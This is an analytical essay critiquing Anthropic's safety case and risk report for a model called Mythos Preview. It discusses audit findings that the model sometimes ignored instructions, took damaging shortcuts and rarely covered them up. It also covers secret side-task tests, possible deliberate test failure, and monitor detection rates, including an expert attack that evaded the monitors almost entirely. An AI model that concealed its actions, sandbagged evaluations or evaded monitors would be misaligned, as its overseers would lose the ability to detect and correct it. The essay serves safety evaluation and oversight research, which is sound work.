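The conclusion depends on judgement at several points, beginning with the audit. The audit found no sign of hidden goals, and Anthropic lists three possible explanations: the model has no dangerous tendencies, it concealed them, or the audit never created the conditions that bring them out. Concealment seems unlikely because the model is poor at keeping secrets. In one set of tests, it completed a secret side task undetected about 3.8% of the time when it wrote out long reasoning (earlier models almost never managed this). Anthropic responds to the third explanation by pointing out that the audit drew on real work by its staff. It then judges that "on balance" the first explanation is significantly more likely.

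The audit found that when Mythos Preview got stuck on a task, it occasionally ignored instructions and took damaging shortcuts, and in rare cases it tried to cover them up. Anthropic interprets this as recklessness in pursuing the assigned task and has no evidence of a hidden goal. An assessor could accept all of these observations but dispute that interpretation.

The list of pathways, like a list of hazards, may be incomplete. Anthropic claims only that these six and similar pathways cover the vast majority of the risk. It also writes that it doesn't believe anyone understands such risks deeply, which makes "vast majority" hard to defend.

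The final step, from the grades of individual factors to a "very low" risk, has the least visible support. Across the six pathways, Anthropic lists 21 factors that reduce the risk, and grades 11 of them "moderate" and 10 "weak". Many weak barriers can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail together, and Anthropic gives no rule for combining the grades.

The audit and the monitoring both depend on the model being bad at keeping secrets, so they are not independent legs of the argument. Anthropic considers it unlikely that Mythos Preview deliberately failed the tests of secret-keeping, but can't rule it out. A model that had done so might be able to deceive both the auditors and the monitors.

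Anthropic's broader risk report of August 2026 raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence. That may be sensible caution, but if the same arguments fit either rating, a critic who refuted one of the arguments wouldn't know whether the rating should change.

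### A calculation that readers can check

The April report contains one small calculation about how often a misaligned model would attack. Anthropic wants to show that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, which would give the monitors a second chance to catch it. It imagines a model that has n good opportunities and attacks at each with the same probability, independently of the others. The model picks the probability that makes exactly one attack as likely as possible, which is 1/n. The chance of exactly one attack is then

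(1 − 1/n)^(n − 1)

For large n, this is about 37%. Anthropic concludes that the model has a 63% chance of either never attacking or attacking at least twice. The 63% is correct, but the formula printed beside it gives the 37%.

But the 63% includes a 37% chance that the model never attacks. The chance of two or more attacks is only 26%, so if the model does attack, the chance that it attacks more than once is 26 out of 63, or about 42%. A model that attacked more rarely would be even less likely to give the monitors a second chance. The calculation shows that the model couldn't count on attacking exactly once, which is some reassurance, but it doesn't support the claim that one attack would probably be followed by another.

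This mistake hardly changes the overall risk. A reader can find it easily because Anthropic wrote down its assumptions, but can't check the step to "very low" in the same way.

### What a clean evaluation shows

Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in July 2026 that a clean evaluation result is evidence that a model is aligned only to the extent that the evaluation would have caught a misaligned one. Bayes' theorem shows how much the chance of catching a misaligned model matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 3% chance of being misaligned, and that the evaluation raises a false alarm on 1% of well-aligned models.

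| Chance that the evaluation catches a misaligned model | Chance of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 87% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 2.1% |
| 0% | 3.0% |

A clean result from the best of these evaluations reduces the risk to about a seventh of what it was, but one from the 30% evaluation leaves more than two thirds of the risk. The developer would publish the same clean result in both cases.

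Researchers can estimate the chance of detection by deliberately training a model to misbehave and seeing whether the auditors notice. Anthropic describes trials with 19 such models, of which its audits caught 15.

| Deliberately misaligned models | Caught |
|---|---|
| One trained to be subtly misaligned | 1 of 1 |
| Ten instructed to show odd behaviours | 7 of 10 |
| Four trained on realistic variants of Anthropic's own process | 4 of 4 |
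| Three trained to undermine Anthropic, but not to conceal it | 3 of 3 |
| One that wrote faulty code only after repeated use with the same memory file | 0 of 1 |

Using 15 out of 19 as the detection rate in Bayes' theorem would be a mistake, because Anthropic used different methods in different trials, most of the models were much less capable than Mythos Preview, and researchers chose how well each one hid its bad behaviour. The audit missed the model whose bad behaviour appeared only under unusual conditions. Anthropic replies that its monitors detected this model's behaviour, and that the conditions didn't arise in Anthropic's current internal use. The second reply would no longer hold if somebody introduced a new tool.

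The test results for the monitors vary even more widely. The monitors are AI models that review what Mythos Preview writes and does, usually afterwards. The figures are for the improved version in use when the report was published.

| What the monitor had to catch | Caught |
|---|---|
| Secret side tasks in a public test, with written reasoning | 97% |
| Secret side tasks that Mythos Preview completed in a test closer to its real work | 93% |
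| Attacks written by an AI model | 14 of 15 |
| Attack strategies devised by a human expert with medium effort | 7.5 of 10 |
| The human expert's best strategy | about 0% |

An expert from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system. The detection rate depends on what the attacker knows. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview doesn't know the system's weak points and couldn't work them out without feedback. It admits that its safeguards rely to a significant extent on "security by obscurity".

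Some of the test sets are also very small. The monitor caught all five attacks from an internal exercise, but a monitor that missed 45% of such attacks would still have a 5% chance of catching five in a row. By the reasoning behind the failure-free testing rule, the five successes show with 95% confidence only that the monitor misses fewer than 45% of such attacks. This result also applies only to attacks like the ones people tried.

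Models can also recognise that they are in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation, so all evaluations are proxies. In one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although most people would fear the opposite. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. To make an absolute claim such as "very low", the developer also needs to know how much behaviour differs between tests and real use, and in which direction.

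### Adding structure and numbers

An explicit outline would help readers see which claims an argument depends on. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) provides one for an AI agent that learns through debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. The case has four main claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
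2. Doing well at the game implies that the system is mostly honest.
3. The system won't become much less honest once people are using it.
4. Its users can tolerate some errors.

A critic can see at once that the argument depends mostly on the second claim, because a system might also win debates by being persuasive. The sketch is explicit about this and lists research problems that somebody would have to solve before the argument became convincing, much as an author using Assurance 2.0 can leave a side-claim unsupported as a reminder. This makes the sketch easier to criticise than Anthropic's report, but it is only a plan for an argument about a system that nobody has built.

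Numbers would also make Anthropic's wording clearer. If "moderate confidence" means 80%, there is a 20% chance that the model would attempt something harmful and a 20% chance that an attempt would get past the safeguards, which gives a 4% chance of a successful attempt. If it means 95%, the chance is 0.25%. Both calculations assume that the two doubts are independent. If a model that would attempt harm is always one that can evade the safeguards, the chances are 20% and 5%. These figures are invented, and the chance of serious harm would be lower because many successful attempts would do little damage. But the report's wording is consistent with all four results, and the highest is 80 times the lowest.

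Giving numbers leaves open how to combine them, and Graydon and Holloway's warning about untested formulas also applies here. Even without publishing a combined figure, a developer could state what it means by "moderate" and whether it treats the audit and the monitors as independent.

### What outside reviewers can see

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies on developers to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify those disclosures. How much anyone can verify depends on what the developers let them see. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy.

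METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show that access lets reviewers see more than the public can. For a review in March, Anthropic let METR (2026) read five passages that the company had removed from a public report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and answered more than two dozen questions.

In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report, from February, didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Its reviewers had seen the questions, which were in a supplement that Anthropic kept private. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially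 before it could do all of the work.

Six months later, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR found that something very like this was happening. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI, although Anthropic's researchers still used their models mainly as assistants. The missing branch of the argument that the critics identified in May therefore mattered.

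METR couldn't have made its estimate of the speed-up from public data alone. Infobae notes that Anthropic's own documents for a recent model had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. Using Anthropic's index of test results, METR got 1.9 times, and explained that its figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The difference is modest, since the margin of error (1.5 to 2.8) covers both figures.

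METR also compared the public August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Readers of METR's findings have the same difficulty as readers of Anthropic's. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence that was most useful for the conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Readers are again relying on engineering judgement, this time an outside expert's instead of the developer's. METR is probably easier to trust on this question because it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they do give it access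 and free use of their models.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that worries METR.

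The argument has some force, and it is even stronger for the monitors. Anthropic withheld details of the monitors' weak points partly so that future models wouldn't find them in search results or training data. A nuclear operator can describe a weakness in its shutdown software without any risk that the software will read about it. Some confidentiality is therefore part of the safeguard, so full publication can't be the standard for a frontier model.

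Reviewers can at least tell the public how much the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing removed from it was important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR's November report stated that removed material was important to its conclusions. Neither statement lets readers check the reasoning, but readers who have both know to rely less on the November report.

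Anthropic also had an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, review its August report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily removed anything. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing the model's conflict of interest. In that time, a model can search far more internal material than a visiting expert can. But if Claude models might be misaligned, a favourable review by one of them is weak evidence.

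### How much of safety engineering transfers

Bloomfield and Rushby are experienced advocates of applying traditional safety engineering to AI. Their *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) divides the engineering of a critical system, such as an autopilot, into eight steps. Engineers first describe the environment and what the system must do in it. They look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work, verify that the finished product meets the requirements, and write the assurance case.

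They report that verification failures have caused no accidents in modern aircraft. The accidents came from requirements that didn't deal with every hazard. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers hadn't dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

Frontier models make nearly all of these steps harder. A developer who doesn't know what customers will use the model for can't describe the environment or list its hazards. Nobody understands in detail how a trained model works, so it is also difficult to specify and verify. For weakly assured components, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a guard, a separate and much better understood component that checks what the first one does. They criticise relying on adjustments to the model itself, because the model would then be guarding against its own failures.

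In 2024, company safety frameworks were criticised for not mentioning guards or layers of defence. That criticism is now out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic both describe several layers. But a safety case can rely on a guard only as far as there is evidence that the guard works. Anthropic's monitors are Claude models too, and they almost never caught the best human attack.

Other methods transfer more easily. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes how researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI applied three safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a typical AI developer, which they reconstructed from public documents. They found that a named official could approve temporary use of a model before an audit had finished, but the documents named nobody who could withdraw it. They also found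 that when an AI agent submits code, it attaches its own explanation, and reviewers tend to accept the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The companies may have solved some of these problems internally, but the researchers could identify them without any theory of how the model thinks.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want to rethink the foundations of frontier AI safety cases from within the safety-engineering tradition. Long (2026), a doctoral student among safety researchers at York, is more doubtful. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long argues that anyone who applies safety-engineering methods to a highly capable AI system soon meets unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, a field that studies what it means for something to be an agent with goals.

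Long explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. It has to be wide enough to include the risks they are responsible for, but not so wide that they have to answer for things they can't control. They also specify the conditions of use, and usually consider harm from intended use, not from an adversary. Anthropic's six pathways show why these conventions are hard to apply to a frontier model. Mythos Preview could itself be the adversary, and if it corrupts the training data of a later model, it isn't obvious whether the later model lies inside the boundary.

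Anthropic's report also supports Long's point about basic concepts. Its central claim is that the model has no "coherent misaligned goals". Anthropic suggests the share of all possible inputs that lead to misaligned computations as a rough measure of coherence. It says that calculating this share would require perfect insight into the model, and that even then it might not be clear which computations to call misaligned. When Anthropic checked whether its training tasks could encourage a model to seek power, it found no satisfactory definition of a "narrow" task. Instead, it had an early version of Mythos Preview score the tasks, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores.

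A tester could refute the claim that a system "fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands" by counting failures. Nobody can yet refute the claim that a model "has no coherent misaligned goals" in this way, because it lacks a precise definition, and no notation or formula would supply one. This is a serious objection to a safety case that rests on the model's goals. It matters less for claims about what the model can access, who can switch it off, and how often a monitor catches a given kind of attack, because engineers can define and test those now.
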